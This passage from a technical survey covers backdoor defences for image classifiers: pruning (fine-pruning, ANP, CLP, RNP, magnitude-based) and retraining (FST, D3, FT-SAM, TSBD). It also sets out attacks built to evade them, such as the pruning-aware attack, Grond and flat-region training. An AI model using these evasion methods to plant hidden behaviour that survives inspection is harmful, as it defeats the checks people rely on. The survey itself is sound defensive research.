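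The decoy also works only if the trigger is easier to learn than the ordinary task. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for attacks with more complex meaning. They tested only image classifiers, so it is uncertain whether a small branch could capture a backdoor in a model that writes text, where the trigger might be a topic or a situation instead of a fixed pattern.

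## Pruning the units that carry a backdoor

A decoy branch helps only a developer who controls the training run. Someone who downloads a finished model has to repair it. Pruning, one of the oldest ways to do this, sets chosen units to zero. In a convolutional network, this usually means removing a whole channel. The hard part is deciding which units to remove, usually without knowing the trigger.

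### Fine-pruning

Gu and colleagues had found neurons that were active only when a trigger was present. In their work on fine-pruning, Liu and colleagues turned this into a rule for repair:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the channel with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
3. Keep removing channels in this order until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount.
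4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean data.

In an invented example, a layer has five channels and the defender will accept a loss of 4 points of clean accuracy before fine-tuning.

| Channels removed | Average clean activation of the latest one | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98.0% | 99% |
| A | 0.00 | 98.0% | 99% |
| A, B | 0.01 | 97.9% | 60% |
| A, B, C | 0.03 | 97.5% | 2% |
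| A, B, C, D | 0.90 | 90.2% | 2% |

Channel A does nothing on any input, B and C respond to the trigger, and D serves the network's normal task. Removing D lowers accuracy too much, so the defender puts it back and fine-tunes the network without A, B and C. The defender never sees the last column, so the stopping rule has to use clean accuracy.

Liu and colleagues saw the same three phases in real networks, though the ASR dropped sharply only after they removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels. They tested three backdoors. A pair of sunglasses made a face recogniser identify the wearer as a chosen person, a noise pattern made a speech recogniser label each digit as the next one, and a Post-it note made a traffic-sign detector misclassify the sign, with no particular wrong class as the target. Pruning without fine-tuning reduced the ASR from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for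 traffic signs.

### Why fine-tuning can miss a silent neuron

It might seem simpler to skip the pruning and fine-tune the whole network on clean data. But fine-tuning changes a weight only if the weight affects the loss on the clean examples. Suppose a neuron outputs $a = \max(0, w \cdot x + b)$ and passes $va$ to a neuron in the next layer, whose total input is $s$. The gradients that training uses to update $w$ and $v$ are

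$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\mathbf{1}[w \cdot x + b > 0]\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,a$$

If a neuron outputs zero on every clean input, training on those inputs gives its incoming and outgoing weights zero gradient. The weights stay as the attacker left them, unless the training also shrinks all weights slightly at each step.

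| Task | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, fine-pruning | ASR, no defence | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 99.0% | 98.8% | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9% | 87.3% | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The speech and traffic-sign results fit this explanation, but the face result does not. Fine-tuning alone removed the face backdoor, so that backdoor must have depended on some weights that fine-tuning on clean faces could still change. The traffic-sign figures are high partly because any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

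### Putting both behaviours on the same neurons

Fine-pruning ranks neurons for removal on the assumption that those behind the backdoor are least active on clean data. Liu and colleagues designed a pruning-aware attack to break this assumption. The attacker trains the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also activate and leaves the dormant neurons in place as decoys, so a defender who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys first.

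In the face recogniser, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. Pruning eventually stopped the backdoor, but by then clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. In the speech recogniser, pruning until the attack success rate fell to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

This attack is vulnerable to fine-tuning, because the backdoor sits on neurons that respond to clean inputs and therefore receive gradients. Fine-pruning reduced the ASR of the pruning-aware attack from 99.8% to 0% for faces, from 78.0% to 0% for speech and from 89.9% to 36.6% for traffic signs, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points. Fine-tuning alone matched it for faces and came close for traffic signs (41.9%), but left an ASR of 52.0% for speech. An attacker therefore risks losing the backdoor to pruning if it is on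 silent neurons, or to fine-tuning if it is on shared ones. Liu and colleagues pointed out, however, that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning converges without removing the backdoor.

### Sensitivity to changes in the weights

Later researchers looked for signs other than silence. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to do as much damage as possible on clean data:

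$$\max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\in\, [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((1+\delta)\odot w,\; (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean images, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\odot$ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by the number for that neuron. Backdoored networks made more errors than clean ones under the same limit $\epsilon$, and most of these errors were predictions of the attacker's target class, even though no image had a trigger.

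For example, a backdoor neuron might receive a weighted input of 0.9 on a clean image and have a bias of −1. Its total is then −0.1, so it outputs zero. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the total can rise to $1.4 \times 0.9 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.66$, and the neuron becomes active without the trigger.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) then gives each neuron a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 and looks for masks that keep the network accurate both with and without the damage:

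$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m \odot w, b) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi \,\in\, [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

Wu and Wang's method removes the neurons whose mask values end below a threshold. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights but needs only 4,810 masks, so a few hundred clean images are enough. Using 500 CIFAR-10 images, they reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five attacks and to 4.0% for a sixth. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

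Unlike fine-pruning, ANP searches every layer, and the choice of layer can greatly affect the result. In a four-layer digit classifier, Wu and Wang cut the ASR to 0.4% by removing two neurons from the second layer, and clean accuracy remained at 99.0%. Removing 150 neurons from the fully connected layer instead left the ASR at 4.4% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.5%.

ANP's settings are harder to choose than these results suggest. Against an attack that blends a pattern into the whole image, the ASR depended on $\epsilon$ and on how many steps the search for damage took:

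| $\epsilon$ | Steps | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 31.3% | 94.3% |

At both values of $\epsilon$, the setting with higher clean accuracy also left more of the backdoor, so a defender who chose by clean accuracy would have picked the wrong setting. Wu and Wang suggest tuning the method on a known attack first, and they found similar trends across the attacks they tried.

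### Sensitivity to the input

A small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so some channels should react strongly to small changes in the image. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured this reaction directly for a known trigger and called it the trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel $k$ in layer $l$,

$$\text{TAC}^{(l)}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \big\lVert F^{(l)}_k(x) - F^{(l)}_k(\delta(x)) \big\rVert_2$$

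where $D$ is a set of clean images, $F^{(l)}_k(x)$ is the channel's output and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. TAC is a tool for studying backdoors, since a defender rarely has the trigger.

To do without it, Zheng and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that caused it. It is hard to compute for a channel deep in a network, but the weights give an upper bound:

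$$\lVert F^{(l)}_k \rVert_{\text{Lip}} \;\leq\; \lVert w^{(l)}_k \rVert \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

Here $w^{(l)}_k$ holds the channel's own weights, and $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any vector. All channels in a layer share the same product, so the defender only has to compare the size of each channel's own weights. For convolutional channels, the method arranges these weights as a matrix $W^{(l)}_k$ and removes the channel if

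$$\sigma(W^{(l)}_k) > \mu^{(l)} + u\,s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\sigma$ across the layer. If the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.2 and $u$ is 3, the method removes every channel above 1.6.

Channel Lipschitzness-based pruning (CLP) needs no data and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues used it to reduce the average attack success rate (ASR) of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes and larger images, the average ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9%.

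The rule can only find outliers. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of a layer's channels can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean, however the weights are distributed. With $u = 3$, CLP can therefore remove at most a tenth of any layer, so if an attacker spreads a backdoor over more channels than that, some of them will remain. The best value of $u$ also varies between architectures: it was about 9 for one network, but 9 did not work for the others. A defender with no data cannot check whether the chosen value works.

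### Unlearning the ordinary task, and weighing the filters

*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) reverses the usual approach by first making the network forget its ordinary task. The method (RNP) trains the network to do badly on a few clean images, then uses the same images to learn a mask for each filter that brings the accuracy back:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta), \qquad \min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \mathcal{L}(m \odot \hat{\theta})$$

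The first step damages the neurons used for clean images but largely preserves those that carry the backdoor, so the damaged network tends to predict the attacker's class for every image. The second step restores accuracy, which requires suppressing the surviving backdoor neurons. The defense then prunes the filters with low mask values.

A related criterion uses the size of the weights. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that contribute little. A filter that is large but matters little to clean accuracy may therefore be doing some other job. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look for such filters by penalising size:

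$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \Big[\mathcal{L}(m \odot \theta) + \lambda \sum_{j} m_j \lVert \theta_j \rVert_2 \Big]$$

where $\theta_j$ holds the weights of filter $j$. A large filter keeps its mask near 1 only if clean accuracy depends on it. This was enough for simple attacks, but some newer backdoors used small filters. The full method therefore adds an unlearning step like RNP's, and another step that protects the filters most important for clean accuracy.

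Li and colleagues also tested whether separate filters handle the backdoor and the ordinary task. They removed filters one at a time and measured the loss on clean and on triggered images. Removing some filters raised both losses, even though none of the attacks in this test was designed to evade pruning. Pruning can therefore reduce accuracy even when the attacker did not deliberately make the two tasks share neurons.

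The pruning method worked less well when the attacker poisoned fewer images. With 2,500 poisoned images, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a simple patch from 100% to 0.4% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. With only 250, the ASR after pruning was 10.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.8%.

These criteria differ in what the defender must have:

| Criterion | Sign of a backdoor unit | Clean data | Trigger |
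|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Low activation on clean inputs | Yes | No |
| ANP | Weight changes make clean images go wrong | Yes | No |
| CLP | Unusually large weights for its layer | No | No |
| TAC | Output changes when the trigger is added | Yes | Yes |
| RNP | Hinders recovery after unlearning | Yes | No |
| Magnitude | Large weights, small effect on clean accuracy | Yes | No |

### How the methods compare

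Li and colleagues tested five of these methods against ten attacks, using ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. Seven of the attacks only poison the training data, while the other three are more advanced and include attacks that manipulate training itself. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) for each group.

| Method | Seven data-poisoning attacks | Three advanced attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 47.6% | 89.8% |
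| ANP | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| CLP | 4.1% | 61.8% |
| RNP | 1.7% | 15.3% |
| Magnitude | 1.2% | 10.7% |

Fine-pruning succeeded in 2018 but clearly not against later attacks. It also reduced average clean accuracy to 84.4%, the lowest of the five. Magnitude pruning's small lead over RNP deserves some caution because Li and colleagues were testing their own method.

The results also vary a good deal between research groups. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, ran three of the same combinations of attack and defence, again with ResNet18 and CIFAR-10:

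| ASR after the defence | Zheng and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning against a patch | 3.0% | 25.3% | 71.7% |
| Fine-pruning against WaNet's warping | 1.0% | 69.7% | 4.6% |
| CLP against a patch | 1.4% | 1.3% | 49.0% |

The groups used different poisoning rates, amounts of clean data and settings, any of which could explain the gaps in their results. ANP was more consistent. It left an ASR between 0.5% and 1.1% against a patch in the tests by Wu and Wang, Li and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues. Still, a single figure is not a reliable measure of how a pruning method normally performs.

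CLP was also much weaker on a different architecture. Xu and colleagues tested it on InceptionNeXt, a more recent image network, with 200 classes from ImageNet. After CLP, the patch attack still worked 64.9% of the time and WaNet 99.8%, although neither attack was designed to evade CLP.

### Closing the activation gap

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, attacked a form of pruning that came from a defence called Neural Cleanse. It first reconstructs a likely trigger, then removes the neurons with the largest gap between their average activation on clean inputs, $\bar{z}_c$, and on triggered ones, $\bar{z}_b$:

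$$|\bar{z}_c - \bar{z}_b|$$

Like TAC, this criterion assumes that backdoor neurons react strongly to the trigger. Tan and Shokri gave the defender the real trigger, as if the reconstruction had been perfect.

The first attack trained the network so that the backdoor neurons had tiny activations on every input, but later layers still responded to their faint signal. This shrank the gap between the neurons' activations on clean and triggered inputs. In a network that classified German traffic signs, pruning had removed the ordinary backdoor while lowering clean accuracy by about 8%. Against the new attack, pruning removed clean neurons first, so accuracy collapsed, and the attack success rate rose as the signals competing with the backdoor disappeared.

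This attack is specific to one way of ranking neurons for pruning. Fine-pruning would first remove the neurons with tiny activations on every input, so a defender who switched to that criterion might well defeat the attack. Tan and Shokri did not test this.

Their second, more general attack trained a small extra network to tell clean from triggered inputs by their activations, and trained the main network to make this impossible. Pruning could then completely remove the backdoor from a CIFAR-10 classifier only by reducing its accuracy on clean inputs to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing. The attack took 1,000 passes through the data to evade pruning, compared with 30 to evade two defences that filter the training set.

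The evidence against pruning is limited, however, because it comes from only two of the four planned combinations of network and dataset. The researchers left out the other two because pruning already failed there against the ordinary backdoor. They also did not fine-tune the networks after pruning, the step that had defeated the pruning-aware attack.

### Spreading the backdoor over many units

Xu and colleagues first tested twelve existing attacks and found that every one failed against at least one defence that prunes or fine-tunes the model. Their TAC measurements showed that this was because a few neurons in each backdoored network reacted to the trigger far more than the rest, even in attacks designed to make triggered images and their activations look normal.

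Grond is an attack for someone who trains a model and distributes it. It is designed to evade defences that assume backdoor units are outliers. The trigger is an almost invisible pattern that resembles features of the target class. Throughout training, the attacker checks the network with a version of the criterion used by the CLP defence and weakens any channel that stands out, so the backdoor has to form across many channels that look ordinary.

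The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 after each of four pruning defences. Narcissus, the strongest of the older attacks in the table, also builds its trigger from features of the target class.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 71.7% | 1.1% | 49.0% | 13.8% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 96.5% | 49.2% | 97.8% | 94.6% |
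| Grond | 98.0% | 99.7% | 94.0% | 87.9% | 85.2% |

Clean accuracy was 93.4% before the defences and between 91.4% and 93.3% after each of the four, so a defender checking only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. When the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the training images instead of 5%, Grond's ASR was still at least 84.0% after every defence. Xu and colleagues did not test magnitude pruning.

The toning-down step probably does not fully explain why the attack survives CLP. Xu and colleagues report that CLP could defend against the same trigger when the attack omitted that step. But the step made almost no difference in InceptionNeXt, where CLP left an ASR of 96.6% without it and 96.9% with it.

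Xu and colleagues also tried two defences aimed at Grond. In the first, the defender had the real trigger and pruned the neurons with the highest TAC. For each of ten older attacks, some pruning threshold removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. For Grond, pruning the high-TAC neurons reduced clean accuracy, because those neurons were also needed to classify clean inputs.

Xu and colleagues overstate the strength of TAC when they call it the strongest type of defence because it uses the exact trigger. TAC ranks neurons by how much they react to the trigger, not by how much the attack depends on them, and it scores each neuron separately. A defender with the trigger could instead search directly for a set of masks that lowers the ASR while preserving accuracy. Grond might also survive this search, but its resistance to TAC pruning does not show that it would.

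The second defence added random noise to the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each channel. At the highest noise level, the clean accuracy of the network backdoored by Grond fell from 94.2% to 84.3%, while the attack success rate rose from 98.0% to 99.7%. A clean network lost about as much accuracy under the same noise.

Fine-pruning left Grond's attack success rate at 99.7%, even though it includes a fine-tuning step. The most effective defence that Xu and colleagues tried was FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weights throughout the network. It kept the success rates of all twelve older attacks at or below 24%, but Grond still succeeded 80.1% of the time.

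## Retraining selected layers of a backdoored model

To prune a network, a defender has to decide which units carry the backdoor. Retraining on clean data seems to avoid that decision, because the training process determines which weights change. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) argues that retraining the whole network is enough if the defender chooses the learning rate well.

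Super-fine-tuning repeatedly raises the learning rate to a peak and lowers it again, with smaller peaks later. In experiments, high learning rates helped remove the backdoor, while low ones preserved accuracy on clean images. In one test, a user adapted a downloaded model to classify CIFAR-10 images, and a patch trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 94.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 22.1% after 100 passes through the data. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to 9.6% within three passes, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images.

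The conditions favoured the defender. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, a large share. A defender repairing a trained classifier had a clean version of its original training set. Later experiments gave the defender less clean data and often used fewer poisoned images.

### How much of the network to retrain

*Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* (2022) compares three amounts of retraining. The researchers poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 and retrained ResNet18 for ten passes over clean images equal to 10% of the training set. The label-consistent attack in the table puts its trigger only on images that already belong to the target class.

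| Layers retrained | Patch | Blended patch | Label-consistent | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 83.1% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Final classifier | 97.4% | 83.2% | 100% | 98.3% |
| One layer chosen as critical | 96.7% | 55.9% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| All layers | 96.3% | 0.8% | 86.8% | 62.2% |

Retraining the final classifier had no useful effect on the attack success rate. Clean accuracy changed by at most one percentage point in every case, so the defender could not use it to tell which backdoors had survived.

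Retraining everything did better, but its results vary a great deal between experiments. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, and Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested it on a similar network with 10% of the images poisoned and half as much clean data:

| ASR after retraining all layers | Patch | Blended | WaNet |
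|---|---|---|---|
| *Suppressing Model Shortcuts* | 96.3% | 0.8% | 62.2% |
| Zhu, Wei and colleagues | 1.7% | 82.2% | 1.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | 1.5% | 96.1% | 17.1% |

The first experiment blended a small patch into the image, while the other two blended in a whole picture, which probably explains some of the disagreement in the middle column. But the patch results differ just as much, even though the triggers there were similar.

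Whether retraining works may depend partly on the share of training images that are poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) varied this share from 20% down to 0.5% for four attacks. When it was 10% or more, retraining only the final classifier brought the success rate of every attack below 5%. At 1% or less, that method failed almost completely, and retraining the whole network was not much better.

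They traced the failure to the features, meaning the activations that enter the final classifier. In plots of a network trained with 10% of images poisoned, the triggered images formed a separate group, so a new classifier could learn to treat them differently. With 1% poisoned, the triggered images were mixed in with real members of the target class. This is close to the ideal case for an attacker, where retraining the later layers cannot help. However, the plots cover only one attack, and the poisoning rate cannot fully explain the failure, since the blended trigger survived full retraining at a 10% rate in two of the experiments above.

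Min and colleagues then tried to force the features to change by replacing the final classifier with random weights. The table gives averages over the four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%:

| Layers retrained | Final classifier at the start | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 94.7% | 90% |
| Final classifier | Original | 94.4% | 91% |
| All layers | Original | 92.6% | 74% |
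| All layers | Random | 93.6% | 53% |
| All except the final classifier | Random, then frozen | 91.8% | 15% |

The method that worked best was to freeze a random final classifier and retrain all the layers before it, which is the reverse of common practice. This forced the earlier layers to learn new features that suited the classifier. But the method was unreliable on German traffic signs, where it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 44%.

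### Why correct examples barely change a backdoor

Neurons that are inactive on clean images receive no gradient from them, as the pruning experiments showed. Active neurons may not change much either, because the network already classifies those images correctly.

Suppose the network gives class $k$ a score $z_k$ and a probability $p_k$. Let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With the usual loss for classification, the gradient for any weight $w$ is

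$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w}$$

If the network gives the correct class of a clean image a probability of 0.99, the factor $p_k - y_k$ for that class is −0.01. The defender doesn't have a triggered image with its correct label. If the network gave the correct label of such an image a probability of 0.001, the factor would be −0.999, and the gradient with respect to that class's score would be about 100 times as large as for the clean image.

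Zhu, Wei and colleagues measured these gradients in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network. They were small for all 512 neurons, and no larger for the neurons that reacted most to the trigger. After 100 passes through the clean data, the weights in that layer had hardly changed in size, and the ASR of a blended trigger had fallen only from 97.7% to 82.2%.

Wei and colleagues asked what would happen if the weights moved further in the same direction. If $\theta_{\text{init}}$ is the backdoored network and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ is the result of fine-tuning, the points on a straight line through both are

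$$\theta_t = \theta_{\text{init}} + t\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}})$$

They used all the clean training images, so that a shortage of data could not explain the result. At $t = 1$, where fine-tuning stops, three of the four backdoors still worked well. Slightly beyond that point, the ASR fell sharply while the loss on clean images barely changed. Fine-tuning had moved the model in a useful direction but stopped too early.

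To explain this, they assume that the backdoored network is at a minimum of the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered images get the attacker's label. For small movements, the increase in that loss is then about

$$\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}})^\top H\,(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{init}})$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the increase. The formula also shows how distance can fail, because if the curvature along the path is close to zero, the weights can move a long way without harming the backdoor.

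### Feature shift tuning

Feature shift tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues propose, retrains the whole network but keeps pushing the final classifier away from its old weights. It starts by replacing those weights with random ones, then solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta, w) + \alpha\,\langle w, w_{\text{ori}}\rangle \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert w \rVert = \lVert w_{\text{ori}} \rVert$$

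Here $\theta$ is the weights of the earlier layers, $w$ those of the new classifier and $w_{\text{ori}}$ those of the old one. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean images, and $\langle w, w_{\text{ori}}\rangle$ is the inner product, which is large when the two sets of classifier weights point in similar directions. After each training step, the method rescales $w$ to its original length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without limit by making $w$ longer.

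The gradient of the penalty with respect to $w$ is $\alpha w_{\text{ori}}$. It doesn't depend on the clean images, so it still contributes to the updates of $w$ when the network classifies all of them correctly.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the old classifier scores the target class with the weights $(1, 0)$. Real members of the class and triggered images both have the features $(1, 0)$, so both score 1. If the new weights are $(0, 1)$, both score 0. Training on clean images then moves the features of the real members close to $(0, 1)$, and their score returns to about 1. The triggered images still score 0 if their features don't change.

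The objective does not guarantee this last step. The earlier layers could move the triggered images along with the real ones, and the backdoor would then survive. In the feature plots for two attacks, however, the triggered images did separate from the target class.

In the eight tests behind the previous table, FST left an average ASR of 0.4% and a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Retraining the whole network from a random classifier left an ASR of 53%, so most of the improvement came from the penalty and the fixed length rather than the random start.

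Min and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests, with seven attacks and poisoning rates of 5% or less:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 93.1% | 87.8% | 0.5% |
| German traffic signs | 97.4% | 96.2% | 82.1% | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet (three attacks) | 85.2% | 79.7% | 95.4% | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the defender used 2% of the training set, or 1,000 images, and the highest ASR in any single test was 3.1%. One of the attacks deliberately mixes triggered and clean features by giving some triggered images their correct labels. FST reduced that attack's ASR from 83.0% to 1.4%. The main drawback in these results is the loss of 5.5 points on Tiny ImageNet, where the network was a pretrained transformer.

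### Pushing other layers away from their old weights

Distance-driven detoxification (D3), by Wei and colleagues, applies a similar idea to any chosen set of layers $s$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\lVert \theta_s - \theta_{\text{init},s} \rVert + \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \epsilon\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert \theta_s \rVert = \lVert \theta_{\text{init},s} \rVert$$

The first term rewards distance from the starting weights. The second penalises the network only when its loss on clean images exceeds $\epsilon$. Their usual settings were $\epsilon = 0.1$, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 90%, and $\lambda = 10$. If the clean loss is 0.05, the penalty is zero and training only increases the distance. If the loss rises to 0.3, the penalty is $10 \times (0.3 - 0.1) = 2$, which pushes the clean loss back down.

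D3 and FST are closely related. If both weight vectors have length $C$, then

$$\lVert \theta_s - \theta_{\text{init},s} \rVert^2 = 2C^2 - 2\,\langle \theta_s, \theta_{\text{init},s} \rangle$$

so the largest distance and the smallest inner product occur at the same weights. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe FST as a special case of their method, with the final classifier as the chosen layer and $\epsilon$ at zero. One practical difference is that D3 starts from the old classifier, whereas FST starts from a random one.

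With the linear layers selected, D3 reduced the ASR of a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 0.2%, compared with 96.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. For a smooth, low-frequency trigger, D3 reduced the ASR from 99.3% to 1.3%, compared with 78.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ASR after D3 was 1.3% or less for each of three attacks.

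To test whether the choice of layer matters, Wei and colleagues then applied D3 to ten layers, one at a time, from the first convolutional layer to the final classifier. It countered all six backdoors whichever layer they chose. Clean accuracy held up best with the last three layers and worst with the middle ones. These results suggest that a defender can choose the layer for its effect on accuracy, without first finding the backdoor. They do not show that any single layer contained the backdoor, because the whole network was free to change in every run.

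$\lambda$ needs to be chosen more carefully because, as with adversarial neuron pruning, clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to the best setting. Against the blended trigger, raising $\lambda$ from 10 to 40 improved clean accuracy from 92.3% to 92.8% but increased the ASR from 0.2% to 23.4%.

### Sharpness-aware tuning and flat regions

FT-SAM, the method of Zhu, Wei and colleagues, gets stronger gradients from clean images by first damaging the network slightly. It looks for weights $w$ that perform well even after the worst small change $\delta$:

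$$\min_w \max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(w + \delta) \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert T_w^{-1}\delta \rVert_2 \leq \rho$$

Each FT-SAM training step finds a change to the weights that increases the loss on clean images, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and applies it to the original weights. The matrix $T_w$ contains the absolute value of each weight, so the change can be larger for large weights than for small ones. In the backdoored networks tested, neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger tended to have large weights, and FT-SAM changed those neurons most.

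On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) of ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, with a clean accuracy of 92.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.8%. At the lower poisoning rates that Min and colleagues used, a simplified version of FT-SAM left an average ASR of 22.1%. An attacker can also remove the link between large weights and the backdoor, which may be why the Grond attack survived FT-SAM.

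An attacker can also choose the region of weight space in which the backdoored network ends up. If the backdoor loss has curvature $c$ along some direction, moving a distance $r$ raises it by about $\frac{1}{2}cr^2$. An attacker who reduces the curvature a hundredfold forces the defender to move ten times as far for the same effect. Wei and colleagues built such an attack, following a suggestion by Huynh and colleagues. They trained the backdoored network with sharpness-aware minimisation, the same technique that FT-SAM uses for defence, so that it settled in a flat region. The table compares the ASR after three defences for standard attacks and for the flattest version they tried:

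| Trigger | Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Standard | 1.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Patch | Flat region | 71.2% | 54.8% | 1.2% |
| Blended | Standard | 96.1% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Blended | Flat region | 82.2% | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| WaNet | Standard | 17.1% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| WaNet | Flat region | 21.4% | 18.9% | 1.5% |

FT-SAM lost most of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, and against the blended trigger it did worse. D3 still worked, probably because it keeps moving the model away from the backdoored weights as long as clean accuracy allows. But the attacker only flattened the loss around those weights and did not train against D3 itself.

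### Removing something before retraining

Another way to get useful gradients from clean images is to disable part of the network first, so that it makes mistakes on them. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, do this with a two-stage method called TSBD:

1. Train a copy of the network to do badly on clean images, and record how far each weight changes.
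2. Select the 15% of neurons whose weights changed most in total. In the original network, set to zero the 70% of their individual weights that changed most.
3. Fine-tune on clean images, with a penalty on large gradients to discourage the backdoor from returning.

TSBD's first step resembles that of reconstructive neuron pruning, but it removes the neurons that change most, because a large change does not necessarily damage the backdoor. Lin and colleagues found that forgetting the clean task mainly increased the neurons' activations on triggered images, and that the neurons that changed most also changed most when the network forgot the backdoor.

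After the second step, the ASR of four attacks was zero, but clean accuracy had fallen to between 81% and 83%. Ordinary fine-tuning restored accuracy to about 91% but raised the ASR to between 1.7% and 7.6%. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty raised it only to between 1.4% and 2.6%. Over eight attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%, TSBD reduced the average ASR from 97.3% to 2.2%, with a clean accuracy of 91.7%. TSBD was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the images. Lin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor neurons then change less during the first step and are harder to identify.

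*Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts* removes a connection instead of individual weights. In a ResNet, each block adds its result to a copy of its input, which travels along a skip connection:

$$z_i = f(z_{i-1}) + \gamma z_{i-1}$$

The weight $\gamma$ on a skip connection is normally 1. The researchers found that reducing it at certain layers lowered the attack success rate faster than it lowered clean accuracy. To find such a layer without knowing the real trigger, the defender trains their own trigger into the suspect network and looks for the skip connection where reducing $\gamma$ weakens that trigger most. The defender then sets $\gamma$ to zero there and fine-tunes that layer.

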